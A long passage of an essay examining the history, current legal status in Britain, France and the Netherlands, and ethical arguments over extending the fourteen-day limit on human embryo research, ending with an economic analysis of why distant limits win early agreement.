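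This was a bargain only in a loose sense, since the three dissenting members and most of the 193 MPs who voted against research never agreed to it. Those who did agree were more like the members of the Women's Institutes, who disliked the research but could accept it under conditions. The limit would restrict only scientists working once embryos could survive past day fourteen, and many of them were still at school in 1984 or not yet born.

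## What has happened since embryos came within reach of the limit?

Scientists came close to the limit in May 2016, when two teams reported keeping human embryos alive for almost two weeks, about twice as long as most laboratories had managed. In the ten years since, no country is known to have raised a fourteen-day limit in law. Scientists seem to have obeyed these limits, since nobody is known to have published an experiment that broke one. However, the reasons for the limit now have less support, because several official bodies think fourteen days is too short. The limit also covers less of the relevant research than it once did, because biologists can study some of the same stages of development in structures that the Warnock committee did not have in mind.

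### The experiments of 2016

*Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo* (Deglincerti et al., 2016) describes work at Rockefeller University in New York. *Self-organization of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues* (Shahbazi et al., 2016) describes similar work in Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory at Cambridge. Both teams used embryos donated by IVF patients. They placed each blastocyst in a dish with a surface it could stick to, in place of the lining of the uterus, and fed it nutrient fluids based on a method the Cambridge group had developed for mouse embryos. On successive days, they stopped the growth of some embryos and stained them to see which kinds of cell had formed and where.

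The embryos did much of what an implanting embryo does in the womb, even without any tissue from a uterus. The cells that would form the body separated from those that would help form the yolk sac, and the two groups formed a flat disc with two layers. A cavity opened where the amniotic sac would be. The outer cells began to turn into the types found in an early placenta.

An embryo attached to the bottom of a dish is a poor copy of one in the womb. It spreads out flat, many embryos die in culture, and scientists have very few natural embryos of the same age for comparison. So the experiments showed that a human embryo could survive and organise itself for thirteen days in a laboratory, but not that it was developing normally by then.

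Both teams ended their experiments to stay within the fourteen-day rule, so nobody knows how much longer the embryos would have lived. The Cambridge scientists worked under a British licence and would have committed a crime by continuing. No such law applied to the New York team, which followed international guidelines.

The bioethicists Insoo Hyun and Josephine Johnston and a Rockefeller research administrator, Amy Wilkerson, published *Revisit the 14-day rule* (2016) alongside the two papers. They wrote that the rule had worked partly because scientists had found it technically difficult to break. They also described it as a public policy tool that had never marked the point at which an embryo gains moral status. Croft remembered the Warnock committee holding a similar view.

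In 1984 St John-Stevas predicted "endless pressure" to relax the limit. There was hardly any for three decades. The pressure began in the same week as the first experiments that had to stop because of the rule.

### Twenty-eight days

The 2016 papers prompted the Nuffield Council on Bioethics to hold a workshop on whether there were now persuasive reasons to change the law, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes a collection of views on legal limit*. In 2017 the Council published essays with conflicting views, and it did not ask for a new limit.

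In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, removed embryo culture past fourteen days from its list of prohibited experiments. It set no new limit and asked national academies and funders to discuss the question with the public. It said such experiments should go ahead only with public support, legal permission and a specialised review.

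Later advice has settled on 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended that limit in October 2023, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the British regulator, did so a year later. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the Authority's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at a conference marking forty years since the Warnock Report.

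The British recommendation is the more striking because it comes from the regulator that licenses and inspects the laboratories bound by the limit. The regulator evidently thinks it could enforce a 28-day limit as well as a fourteen-day one, but the 1990 Act gives it no discretion to change the limit.

Both bodies want to double the limit rather than abolish it, so they still accept the Warnock committee's view that research needs a fixed stopping point, but not that this point should be the primitive streak. The usual argument for 28 days is that scientists can study later stages using tissue from miscarriages and terminations, while the two weeks before day 28 remain a "black box". Leseul, Berthet and colleagues (2026), in *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021*, a report for the French parliament's science and technology office, give this as the main argument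 for an extension.

A 28-day limit would also take effect before scientists could reach it, much as the fourteen-day limit did. No published culture of a human embryo has come anywhere near day 28. If the British or Dutch parliament adopted the limit, scientists could use the first part of the extra fortnight fairly soon, but the limit would stop no one until culture methods had improved a great deal.

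### The British review

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics returned to the subject in early 2025 with a much larger project, paid for by Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research. It planned four phases: a review of the science, a review of the ethics, a public dialogue, and a comparison of policy options that would draw on the other three. It published background papers on the science and the ethics in November 2025.

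The public dialogue began a few months later. In February the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced in *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) that more than 100 people from across the United Kingdom would meet to learn about the rule and discuss what might replace it. The Council also arranged conversations with groups that medical research often leaves out. According to the Council's *14-Day Rule Public Dialogue Oversight Group Minutes* (2026), by late April the Summit and these conversations had produced broadly the same values, and the organisers were drafting a report on the dialogue.

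The Nuffield Council on Bioethics prepared a briefing for a parliamentary debate in June 2026. It urged the government to act now to "future-proof" the 1990 Act. It made specific proposals on embryo models made from stem cells, and asked ministers to start thinking about eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. It made no request about the fourteen-day rule, but reported growing calls to extend it. The Council said it did not aim to advocate any particular outcome, and promised a final report in the autumn.

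That report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The timetable had already slipped once, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule project FAQs* had earlier given summer as the date for the findings. On 3 December the Council updated *Public dialogue*, an online version of the material it had used with the public. It presents three possible approaches to the rule through nine fictional conversations, including one between a Christian father and his daughter and another in which a woman and her aunt, a doctor, discuss recurrent miscarriage. The page still presents whether it is time to revisit the rule as an open question.

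Britain has therefore spent a decade discussing the limit without changing it. The regulator has given its answer, but ministers who would rather not reopen an argument about embryos could reasonably wait for the country's main bioethics body to give its own. Nothing in the public record shows that this is why they have waited.

### What the public thinks

Surveys and discussions in Britain suggest that many people would accept a longer limit. A YouGov poll for the BBC in January 2017 found that 48 per cent favoured a limit of 28 days and 19 per cent favoured keeping fourteen. Another 10 per cent wanted a complete ban on embryo research, and the rest did not know. Most respondents had probably never thought about the question before, and a poll can't show what they would say after hearing both sides.

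The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a group of British scientists who study early development, tried a slower method. It brought together about 70 members of the public for several sessions with scientists and ethicists, and published the results in October 2023. BioNews' headline was *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research*. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* went further, reporting that the public had backed the proposals despite some concern that they could lead to genetically altered humans.

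"Open to" is the better description. The seventy participants spent hours with experts, which by design made them no longer typical of the public, so the result should not be read as a poll. The organisers also came from the field that would gain most from an extension. The Nuffield Council's dialogue should be better evidence when its results appear. It involved more people, the research company Ipsos helped to run it, outside consultants evaluated it, and the Council has not taken a side.

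None of these studies measures how strongly opponents feel. British opponents of an extension have so far had no bill to organise around, unlike campaigners in 1985, so the fairly relaxed answers people give researchers may not predict what would happen if ministers introduced one.

### The law in December 2026

The British limit still stands. France is the only country known to have relaxed its limit on embryo culture since 2016, and it raised that limit to fourteen days.

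French scientists used to follow a seven-day limit, which came from the national ethics committee's advice and official practice rather than from the statute. A law of August 2021 replaced it with a fourteen-day limit. The French regulator's *Legal framework* (Agence de la biomédecine, 2025) lists culturing embryos beyond fourteen days among the practices the law strictly prohibits, along with creating embryos for research and adding cells from another species to a human embryo.

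France's seven-day limit was close to what ordinary laboratories could already do, so it began to restrict research almost as soon as the 2016 methods appeared, and it lasted only five more years. But raising the limit was easier for France, which could double it and still say that it was following the international standard. A country that moves from fourteen days to 28 has to defend a number that nobody else uses.

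France will also have to revisit the question on a timetable. It has passed a series of bioethics laws since 1994, and the 2021 law required parliament's science office to evaluate within four years how it was working. The resulting report by Leseul and colleagues puts the next revision in 2028. It gives arguments for and against an extension, including the objection that scientists are still learning to use the second week of development and have no pressing need for the third.

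France's national ethics committee (CCNE) held a public consultation and then issued opinion 153, on bioethical questions for future generations. By 7 December 2026, Gènéthique, a French news site critical of embryo research, had called the committee's thinking unfinished in *Après les Etats généraux de la bioéthique, le CCNE rend son avis* (2026). The committee only advises, so the limit will stay at fourteen days unless parliament changes it.

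In November 2026, three years after the Health Council's advice, the Dutch Senate approved a bill allowing scientists to create embryos purely for research, according to Gènéthique's *Pays-Bas : le Sénat approuve la création d’embryons pour la recherche* (2026). Four members of the Warnock committee considered this worse than research on leftover embryos. The fourteen-day limit seems to be unchanged, since it is in a separate provision from the ban on creating embryos for research, and the bill's stated purpose concerns only their creation.

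It is harder to be sure that no country with a limit has moved past fourteen days, particularly where the limit is in professional guidelines that a ministry can revise without a vote. But such a move would be major news in embryology, and the official reviews of 2026 would probably have mentioned it. The French parliamentary report still describes fourteen days as the de facto international limit for scientists.

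### Has anyone gone past day fourteen?

Writers on the rule disagree about whether anyone could culture human embryos beyond fourteen days. An opinion article on the Nuffield review in PoliticsHome says this "has become possible", and BBC Science Focus agrees. Leseul and colleagues report more cautiously that scientists expect it to be technically possible. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics's December 2026 material says only that scientific advances "may make it possible".

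The careful versions fit the evidence better, since nobody is known to have published such an experiment. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. An embryo that is alive on day 13 would presumably last a little longer if nobody destroyed it, so some embryo could almost certainly have survived into day 15. It is less certain that one could develop even roughly normally until day 21.

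Experiments on monkeys suggest that human embryos might grow past day fourteen. In 2019 two teams in China reported growing embryos of the cynomolgus monkey, whose early development is similar to a human's, to day twenty. The embryos went through at least part of gastrulation, the stage that the fourteen-day rule puts out of reach in humans. In 2023 two more papers reported growing monkey embryos to day twenty-five, when they had begun to form a nervous system. Human embryos may be harder to grow, but it would be surprising if they all failed at day fourteen.

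Human embryo research has meanwhile reached the limit. *A developmental landscape of 3D-cultured human pre-gastrulation embryos* (Xiang et al., 2020) describes how a team in China added a gel to the culture so that embryos kept more of their three-dimensional shape. The team grew some embryos to day fourteen and reported seeing the beginnings of a primitive streak. This was within Chinese guidelines, which count fourteen days and do not mention the streak. In Britain, an inspector might have had to decide whether the streak had "appeared", which would have been hard to judge under a microscope. So the limit, though very clear for a scientist who stops on day ten, is slightly less clear for one who stops at the last possible moment.

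The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that scientists now destroy embryos at fourteen days because of the law rather than the limits of the technology. If so, the rule binds, but only for the few people who can culture embryos to day thirteen. Doing so requires donated embryos, a licence or an ethics committee's approval, and a culture system that most laboratories do not have. The French report's point about the second week implies that many of these people still have plenty to do before day fourteen.

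The best evidence that researchers have obeyed the fourteen-day rule since 2016 comes from places where breaking it would not be a crime. A privately funded laboratory in a permissive American state could probably have tried to grow an embryo to day sixteen without risking prison, but none is known to have done so.

Conscience is only one possible reason for keeping to the limit. American universities have their own committees to review embryo research, and a scientist who ignored them could lose their job or have a paper refused by a journal. Someone who wanted the limit raised would also have good reason to avoid a scandal while regulators were becoming more open to the idea. These pressures are part of how a rule without a statute works, so they count in its favour. They also give any scientist who breaks the rule strong reasons to keep quiet. The absence of published violations is therefore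 good evidence that no one has built an open research programme past day fourteen, but weaker evidence that no one has ever left an embryo in a dish for an extra day.

### Embryo models

Embryo models grown from stem cells let biologists study these stages without growing embryos close to the limit. The models have no day of fertilisation to count from. In 2023 a team led by Jacob Hanna at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models for eight days, after which they looked like human embryos of about day fourteen. They had therefore reached the limit if judged by their appearance, but were six days short of it if judged by their time in the dish. A day count is little use for embryo models because the time they take to reach a given stage depends on how they are grown. A list of developmental landmarks would not fit them all either, since some models skip stages or lack the tissues that would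 become the placenta.

Britain's existing system of regulation does not yet cover research on embryo models. In 2024 the Progress Educational Trust and a Cambridge research network published a voluntary code of practice for scientists there. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the code for now but thinks it may not be enough in the long run. It wants Parliament to make embryo models legally distinct from embryos and to ban implanting the models in a person or an animal. BioNews' *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* explains that the Council also wants to prevent scientists from developing models that can feel pain or have awareness, if that ever becomes possible. Regulators would try out different kinds of oversight within those limits.

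One alternative is to treat the models as embryos and apply the fourteen-day rule to them. The Council rejected this as disproportionate and pointed to Australia, where it says a similar reading of the law has effectively halted the research. Extending the rule would therefore hold back research now, but if the models are left out, the rule covers less and less of what worried the people who wrote it.

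France also regulates embryo models separately from embryos. Scientists must declare research on the models to the regulator, as they do for other work with stem cells, but they don't need the authorisation that embryo research requires. Leseul and colleagues found that neither the regulator nor the scientists had much trouble with this arrangement. They accept that future models may become difficult to tell from real embryos, but argue that the two still won't be equivalent, because an embryo comes from an egg and a sperm and began as part of someone's plan to have a child.

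That legal distinction is workable, but it is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the fourteen-day rule. The Warnock committee's reasons concerned how far an embryo had developed, not where it came from. If a stem cell model one day develops in the same way, those reasons will also apply to it, whatever it was made from or anyone intended.

Members of the public seem to have noticed the difficulty. CCNE's *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026) summarises the French consultation, which included 330 events and about 20,000 people, who the committee warns were not a representative sample. Participants largely supported stem cell research with a medical purpose. They disagreed more about what scientists might turn the cells into, particularly models of embryos and brains, than about the cells' origin or status.

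## Are there good reasons to move the limit now?

The Warnock committee would have recognised most of today's arguments about the fourteen-day rule, but in 1984 it could not have heard the argument that scientists can probably now grow embryos past day fourteen. On its own this is the weakest argument for change, but it affects the others because researchers may now be able to learn things that nobody could have learned in 1984, and keeping the rule has begun to hold back their work.

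### From "can" to "should"

People who want a longer limit often start with the technology. The opinion article in PoliticsHome warns that the 1990 Act "now risks becoming a barrier to innovation", and gives embryos' ability to survive past the limit as an example. Cavaliere calls this the argument of technical feasibility and rejects it, drawing on the philosopher David Hume, because what people can do does not establish what they ought to do. Chan rejects it for the same reason.

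Being able to cross a limit is clearly not a reason to remove it. A ban on something impossible has no effect, and it starts to be useful when people become able to do the thing. If that ability were a reason to remove the ban, we would have to remove every limit as soon as it became useful.

According to Cavaliere, some supporters of embryo research in the 1980s wanted scientists to be free to keep embryos for as long as was technically possible. At the time that was about a week, so the committee's fourteen-day limit already allowed what they wanted in practice, and the two positions would have differed in effect only in 2016.

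People who cite feasibility as a reason to move the limit now usually cite an expected benefit too, and Cavaliere points to a case where this combination worked. In 2015 Britain became the first country to allow mitochondrial replacement, which moves the nucleus of an egg or newly fertilised egg into a donor's cell so that the child does not inherit a disease carried in the mother's mitochondrial DNA. Many people had long regarded heritable genetic changes as off limits, partly because nobody could make them safely. Parliament allowed this one after scientists became able to do so.

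The precedent is weaker than it looks, because feasibility in that case included safety, which matters morally when a technique produces a child. Nobody will be born from a research embryo, so a laboratory's ability to keep one alive has no comparable moral weight. That ability does give Parliament a reason to reconsider the question, because until recently nobody had to decide whether learning about the third week justified growing embryos past fourteen days.

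### What could two more weeks teach?

The main argument for a longer limit is medical. In its November 2025 ethics briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics lists the hoped-for benefits: safer and more successful IVF, a better understanding of miscarriage, and ways to detect, treat or prevent birth defects such as heart abnormalities and spina bifida. Appleby and Bredenoord, who proposed a 28-day limit in 2018, add that scientists could use older embryos to check other techniques. For instance, before anyone tried to have a baby using eggs grown from stem cells or embryos with edited genes, researchers would want to see how such embryos developed after the second week. This second use may put some people off, since someone who could accept a 28-day limit might still oppose gene editing.

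These benefits don't all depend equally on the extra fortnight. Spina bifida occurs when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, fails to close properly in the fourth week, so research on thirteen-day embryos can't show it happening. The case for extending the limit to study pregnancy loss is less clear. By the American board's 1979 estimate, half of all fertilised eggs die within two weeks, so much of the loss happens at ages scientists may already study. The miscarriages that people notice happen later, but their causes could arise before or after day fourteen. Birth defects of the spine and heart are therefore a better argument for changing the law than miscarriage, which campaigners tend to put first.

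Critics reply that scientists have barely used the time they already have. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021), in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, made this objection to Sophia McCully, who had argued for 28 days in the same journal. They pointed out that most discoveries so far had come from the first seven days. They also doubted that an embryo in a dish develops enough like one in the womb for the results to be useful. The Nuffield Council's 2017 workshop had similarly found no significant grounds to expect rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer. In its 2025 briefing, the Council allows that the scientific case may have changed since then, but doesn't say that it has.

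The shortage of embryos is another reason to doubt that the limit is holding the field back. According to the same briefing, British patients donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 and only 675 in 2019. One possible cause is that researchers now have other sources of stem cells and so ask for fewer embryos. Many patients seem willing to donate. In a 2017 survey of 188 people around the time of their IVF treatment, 58 per cent said they would rather donate spare embryos to research than let them be discarded. But clinics with no link to a research team rarely raise the possibility. While embryos are this scarce, growing one to day twenty leaves one fewer for studying day ten. Better arrangements for donation might do more for embryology over the next few years than a change in the law.

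Still, the objection that work before day fourteen is unfinished is more a reason to delay changing the limit than a reason to think fourteen days is the right one. Scientists do not finish studying one week of development before they start on the next, and someone who studies how the heart forms gains little from another decade of work on implantation. Changing the law is also slow. Britain took six years to go from the Warnock Report to the Act, so a Parliament that waited for scientists to finish studying the second week would start far too late, if at all.

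Researchers have some other ways to study the period. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, a 2022 paper on Chinese regulation, describes British work on embryos from pregnancies that ended sixteen to nineteen days after fertilisation. Such embryos give some view of the period, but they are too rare to support much research. The Nuffield Council doubts that embryo models will ever replace embryos, because scientists have to check the models against real embryos.

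The committee would have accepted the argument from benefit in principle, since it used the same argument to justify allowing any embryo research. It had no reason to apply the argument to the third week, because nobody could have obtained the benefit at the time. Cavaliere notes that supporters in 1984 had to ask for faith in future results, whereas by 2016 some were describing the benefits of embryo research as proven. That is true of research on the first week, which has given patients much better IVF. For research on the third and fourth weeks, supporters are again asking for about as much faith as their predecessors did in 1984.

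Cavaliere also objects to how supporters of moving the limit count harms. They count benefits to society but look for harms only to the embryo, and since they think an embryo at this stage can't be harmed, they find none. They leave out a harm that the Warnock committee did count, which is that people who believe embryos deserve protection may feel disregarded by their society.

### If the limit was only a compromise

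Chan argues that the fourteen-day limit was a policy compromise, not a finding about the moral status of the embryo. If so, Parliament could move the limit without crossing a moral boundary and still give the embryo the "special status" that the Warnock Report claimed for it.

This is accurate as history, and it was just as true in 1984. But it only removes an objection to moving the limit, and anyone who wants to move it to day 28 still has to explain why day 28 would be a good limit.

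Blackshaw and Rodger think the moral question deserves more attention than that. The committee did argue that an embryo becomes a distinct individual when the primitive streak appears, and they think anyone who wants a longer limit should answer this argument. They test it against later research on twinning. Conjoined twins may arise, very rarely, as late as day 21, which on the committee's logic could justify up to seven more days. But according to a theory published in 2013, identical twins separate at the embryo's first cell division, which on the same logic would move the limit back almost to fertilisation. Nobody has settled which account is correct, but neither supports a limit of 28 days.

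A limit based on the concern about pain could be much later than fourteen days. Appleby and Bredenoord point out that a 28-day embryo has no working connections between nerve cells and no sensory system, so it cannot feel anything. The British researchers who examined the sixteen- to nineteen-day embryos found that nerve cells had not begun to form.

Appleby and Bredenoord also argue that an embryo in a research laboratory has no potential to become a person, because it is going to be destroyed, and they can't see how destroying it two weeks later makes matters worse. McCully relied on similar reasoning from the philosopher Elselijn Kingma. Blackshaw and Rodger reply that this would justify experiments at any age until a fetus could survive outside the womb, at about twenty weeks. They add that if scientists ever learn to grow a baby entirely outside the body, the argument will fail even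 for the youngest embryos.

This reply seems decisive. The only reason the research embryo has no future is that people have decided to destroy it, and their decision can hardly make destroying it acceptable.

Cavaliere accepts that the rule was a compromise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion to Chan's. For Cavaliere, the rule is valuable because this compromise let people with incompatible beliefs live under the same law. A new limit would have to earn the same standing through a process that takes opponents seriously and doesn't assume they have misunderstood the science. On this view, being a compromise doesn't make the limit easier to change, because a compromise needs the consent of more people than a scientific finding does.

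### A promise that has come due

Matthews and colleagues describe an argument for keeping the limit that concerns trust in scientists. If scientists abandon the limit as soon as policy is the only thing stopping them, they will suggest that nobody can trust them to respect a compromise. Opponents of the research made their concession in 1990, when they lost the chance of a complete ban, but scientists didn't have to make theirs until 2016, when the limit began to constrain their work.

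Nobody could have made this argument in 1984, because there was not yet a promise to keep. It has force now because the rule has existed for decades and people have relied on it.

It is easy to overstate what anyone promised, since Warnock herself had said that the limit might change, and asking Parliament to amend a law doesn't break it. It is also unclear who is entitled to hold scientists to the promise. Committed opponents never accepted the bargain, so reluctant supporters like the members of the Women's Institutes have the better claim, and they can release scientists from the promise if they choose. A poll is a poor way to find out whether they would. A long public discussion like the Nuffield Council's Citizens' Summit is better, though a hundred or so people can't consent for everyone else.

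The timing remains a problem. If a limit lasts only until someone wants to cross it, it has restrained nobody, and the public would have no reason to trust a 28-day limit that replaced it. This objection was very strong in 2016. It is weaker now that scientists have kept for ten years to a limit they could reach, and each further year of compliance weakens it more.

Appleby and Bredenoord had the opposite worry in 2018, that if policymakers refused to revise the rule, people would come to see it as unfit for its purpose and the world would lose one of its few points of agreement on reproductive research. Eight years later the agreement still holds, so it has proved more durable than they feared.

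*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a 2025 commentary in the Hastings Center Report, attributes the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it has built, and urges care over any change. A 28-day limit would be just as clear. The rule would lose some of its stability, since people would know that Parliament had moved it once. The effect on trust, which worried Warnock most, is much harder to predict.

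### Warnock's late view and the slippery slope

Warnock wrote about the limit for the Progress Educational Trust in January 2017, a few months after the two experiments. Scientists had persuaded her that they could learn a surprising amount from just two or three more days, and she conceded that her committee had perhaps been too cautious. But she wanted to keep the rule, "at least for the time being", while researchers made full use of the days they already had. She said she was not particularly proud of this timidity, which she attributed entirely to politics rather than science.

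Warnock worried about a slippery slope, in which permission to study embryos at one age would lead to permission at later ages, and eventually to experiments on fetuses. When Parliament debated the 1990 Act, opponents predicted that any limit would soon go unenforced, as they believed had happened with late abortion. Warnock thought this was a poor comparison, because a doctor can justify a late abortion by the urgent needs of a particular woman, but nobody urgently needs an embryo to live in a dish until day fifteen.

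For a quarter of a century, the rule's survival seemed to prove its opponents wrong. Warnock wrote that their case became more plausible after 2016, since they could now say the rule had lasted only because no researcher knew how to break it. She expected them to treat any extension as the slide they had always predicted, and to use it to attack the whole law. She thought only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could block a slippery slope, and she feared that scientists would ask for a few more days and lose everything they had gained since 1990.

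Chan replied to this kind of argument the following year. She compares the limit to a fence. People can stand behind it, look over the ground on the other side, and then decide whether to move it. Moving it doesn't show that the ground slopes. She adds that people might once have called changes such as votes for women and same-sex marriage slippery slopes, but most people now regard them as progress.

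Chan's reply works against the claim that one extension makes the next inevitable. It is better than McCully's reply that strict regulation makes sliding down the slope illegal. As Blackshaw and Rodger observe, the original opponents predicted exactly this kind of extension, and a law can't prevent a slide that happens by changing the law. But Chan also concedes that supporters of research have often pointed to the limit as a safety net when someone raised the slippery slope. If they move it now, they weaken their best answer to that argument.

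A movable limit is also reassuring only if people will have a reason to stop at the new one. One way to judge a proposal for 28 days is therefore by whether the arguments for it stop applying at about day 28. The argument that a research embryo has no potential applies until the fetus could survive on its own. The argument from medical benefit never stops applying, since there will still be something to learn on day 29. The "black box" argument does stop applying at about day 28, because researchers can then start to get tissue from other sources.

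In 1984, opponents argued that allowing any embryo research would start a slippery slope. They correctly predicted that scientists would press for a longer limit, but their prediction that Parliament would extend it has so far been wrong. Warnock predicted that an attempt to extend the limit would endanger the whole law, which remains untested because no British government has introduced a bill to do so.

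### Twenty-eight days, thirty-five days, or no fixed number

Twenty-eight days has the most support, partly because other tissue becomes available around then and partly because the embryo reaches a visible landmark. *Human embryo research* (De Los Angeles, Benvenisty and colleagues, 2025), a comment article in Nature, proposes the closure of the neural tube as a cut-off, since it comes before the embryo has working nerve cells or any sensation. Like the old limit, the new one would then pair a number of days with something a scientist can see. The tube closes over several days, so a law that relied on it would have to specify the end of the process.

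An American law professor has proposed a limit of 35 days, when the embryo is about eight millimetres long. She or he argues that researchers should use living embryos only when they can't learn the same thing in another way. Many women do not know they are pregnant until a period is well overdue, so tissue from miscarriages and terminations remains scarce until about five weeks after fertilisation. Under the proposal, a legislature or national body would first decide whether research on this stage of development was needed. A local committee would then review each project and approve it only if the scientists showed that no other method would work.

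This proposal has the clearest reason for stopping where it does, but the reason depends on circumstances that could change. The limit ought to come down if early pregnancy tests made tissue available sooner, and go up if governments restricted abortion and tissue became scarcer. Raising the limit for that reason would be a strange result for people who want to protect embryos. The Warnock committee's staff warned against this kind of dependence in 1983.

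Other scholars would move more slowly. Blackshaw and Rodger report that Insoo Hyun and colleagues suggested in 2021 raising the limit by two or three days at a time, and only after extensive public consultation. This is close to the change Warnock thought would be scientifically worthwhile.

Another option is to drop the fixed limit and judge each experiment on its merits, roughly as the International Society for Stem Cell Research now recommends where the law allows. Scientists would have to explain why the expected knowledge justified keeping an embryo past day fourteen. Matthews and colleagues say this would require explicit criteria, expert committees and open procedures, and warn that different committees may reach different decisions on similar projects. Case-by-case review would also give up what Warnock valued most in the rule, that outsiders can check compliance by counting days.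 A committee that could approve any age is unlikely to reassure people who already suspect scientists of going too far. Reviewing each project makes more sense within a fixed outer limit, as in the 35-day plan.

A 28-day limit would partly repeat what happened in 1984. In 2018 Chan expected that an embryo kept past day fourteen would probably soon fail, because nobody understood the signals from the womb well enough to imitate them. Appleby and Bredenoord admit that scientists still have to devise ways to sustain embryos until day 28, perhaps with printed tissue or miniature organs grown from stem cells. They suggest that a longer limit would give researchers the chance to learn how. For some years, then, researchers could promise to stop at day 28 without giving up anything they were able to do.

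But opponents would get less now than they did in 1984. Then they gained a legal limit where there had been none, although it restrained nobody at the time. Now they would give up a limit that restrains a few laboratories for one that, for the time being, would restrain none. They would also have good reason to value the new limit less, because they saw scientists ask for a change as soon as the last one began to bind.

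Parliament would also know more than the Warnock committee did. Monkey embryos had reached day 25 in the laboratory by 2023, so legislators could reasonably expect a 28-day limit to bind in less than the thirty-odd years the fourteen-day limit took. They could decide in advance how to answer a scientist who asks for day 29, which nobody seems to have done in 1984 for day 15. A fairly good answer would be that the scientist can get that tissue elsewhere, provided this is true.

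Moving the limit by two or three days at a time would avoid another long period in which researchers give up nothing by obeying it, because laboratories would probably reach each new limit quite soon. But Parliament would have to reopen the argument about embryos every few years, and anyone who already believed in a slippery slope would see one in the series of short extensions.

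## Why would a limit that was free to adopt survive once it has a price?

People lose nothing to a limit until they can cross it. After that, they lose whatever they would have gained by going further, and the loss grows as their abilities move further past the limit. Under the fourteen-day rule, an embryologist who could keep embryos alive to day 15 loses one day of observation, and one who could keep them alive to day 25 loses eleven. People who accept a limit early therefore face a very different choice from those who later live under it.

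### The price of a distant limit

Suppose a limit will one day make researchers lose 100 a year forever, in whatever units measure the knowledge and treatments they give up. People usually care less about a loss the further off it is, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 5 per cent a year, losing 105 next year is as bad as losing 100 today. An endless loss of 100 a year is then as bad as a single loss of 100 ÷ 0.05, or 2,000, when it begins.

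The same loss of 2,000 counts for less from an earlier date, because it is divided by 1.05 for each year of waiting. It counts as about 1,814 from two years earlier and about 420 from 32 years earlier, which is the time between the Warnock Report and the experiments of 2016.

| When people agree to the limit | Cost if it lasts for ever | Cost if Parliament lifts it after it has bound for ten years |
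|---|---|---|
| 32 years before it binds | 420 | 162 |
| 15 years before | 962 | 371 |
| 2 years before | 1,814 | 700 |
| As it starts to bind | 2,000 | 772 |

These figures are illustrative. A real limit would cost little in its first year and more later, and a lower discount rate would make the distant loss look larger. Agreement also depends on when people expect the limit to bind, even if they turn out to be wrong. Warnock's committee expected the technology sooner than it came, so the cost should have looked higher than 420 to its members.

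Discounting alone doesn't explain early agreement. If the people who want the limit also gain nothing until it binds, discounting shrinks their gain by the same proportion as the other side's loss. Early agreement becomes easier when one side gains something at once and gives something up later, as embryologists did when they gained secure permission to work in return for a limit they could not yet reach. If that permission was worth 500 to them, they would accept a permanent limit that would start to bind in 32 years, a loss with a present value of 420, but refuse the same limit if it would bind in two years, when the present value of the loss is 1,814.

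The limit's expected cost is lower still for someone who thinks Parliament will eventually lift it. Thirty-two years before the limit binds, that cost is 162 if they expect it to be lifted ten years after it starts to bind, and zero if they expect it to be lifted as soon as it binds.

The political scientist James Fearon found a similar effect in agreements between states (*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, 1998). In his model, governments first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then the threat of retaliation has to keep each of them from cheating. When governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, that threat works better, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms because they will have to live with them for longer. If this carries over to a domestic law, people who expect a limit to be temporary will argue less about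 where it falls, but they will also have less reason to respect it later.

It is therefore hard to infer much about people from their agreement to a distant limit. They may care about the limit, expect the technology to arrive very late, or expect to get the limit changed in time. In 1984 both sides had reason to expect a change. It would be much easier to infer the motives of a researcher who accepted, for the same 500, a permanent limit that would bind in two years, because that researcher would have to value the limit itself, or something else that came with it, at 1,300 or more.

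### Before anyone knows who will lose

A limit will restrict some researchers and not others, and early on nobody can say which. The arithmetic leaves this out because it counts all researchers as if they were one person.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock thought this sort of ignorance made agreement on constitutions possible. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), they consider a self-interested person choosing the rules by which a group will make its decisions. This person can't predict whether they will win or lose later disputes, so they favour rules that would suit an average member. Buchanan and Tullock compare this to players settling the rules of a game before anyone knows which rules will help them.

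The political scientist Oran Young took up the idea to explain how governments manage to agree on shared problems such as pollution. In *Political leadership and regime formation*, Young (1991) calls it the "veil of uncertainty", a phrase from Buchanan's later work. People behind this veil know who they are but find it hard to predict how a particular arrangement will affect their interests over time. Young distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people do not know their own place in society.

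The fourteen-day limit would one day frustrate embryologists who studied how the heart forms and hardly affect those who studied fertilisation. In 1984, few embryologists could have said which problem they would be working on in thirty years, or whether they would still be working at all, so they could not easily tell whether the limit would affect their own work.

The veil applied much less to opponents of the research. Buchanan and Tullock warn that their reasoning fails when people can foresee belonging to a permanent group with its own interests. Anyone who believed that embryos deserve protection from fertilisation knew in 1984 which side they would take in 2016. Buchanan and Tullock were also writing about rules for making decisions, such as how large a majority to require, whereas a ban on a named activity makes it fairly easy to predict who will lose. The veil helps explain why scientists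 accepted fourteen days without much complaint, but not why anyone else did.

Early agreement is also easier because nobody yet makes a living from the forbidden activity. When Powell's bill threatened IVF research in 1985, patients at an existing clinic petitioned against it. No patient or company could have petitioned for research on sixteen-day embryos, because no treatment depended on it. A limit that people obey also stops the forbidden activity from gaining customers and employees who would defend it. This protection is incomplete, because laboratories that work just short of the limit may come to want more, and an industry may grow up in a country that has no such limit.

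### What might hold a limit in place

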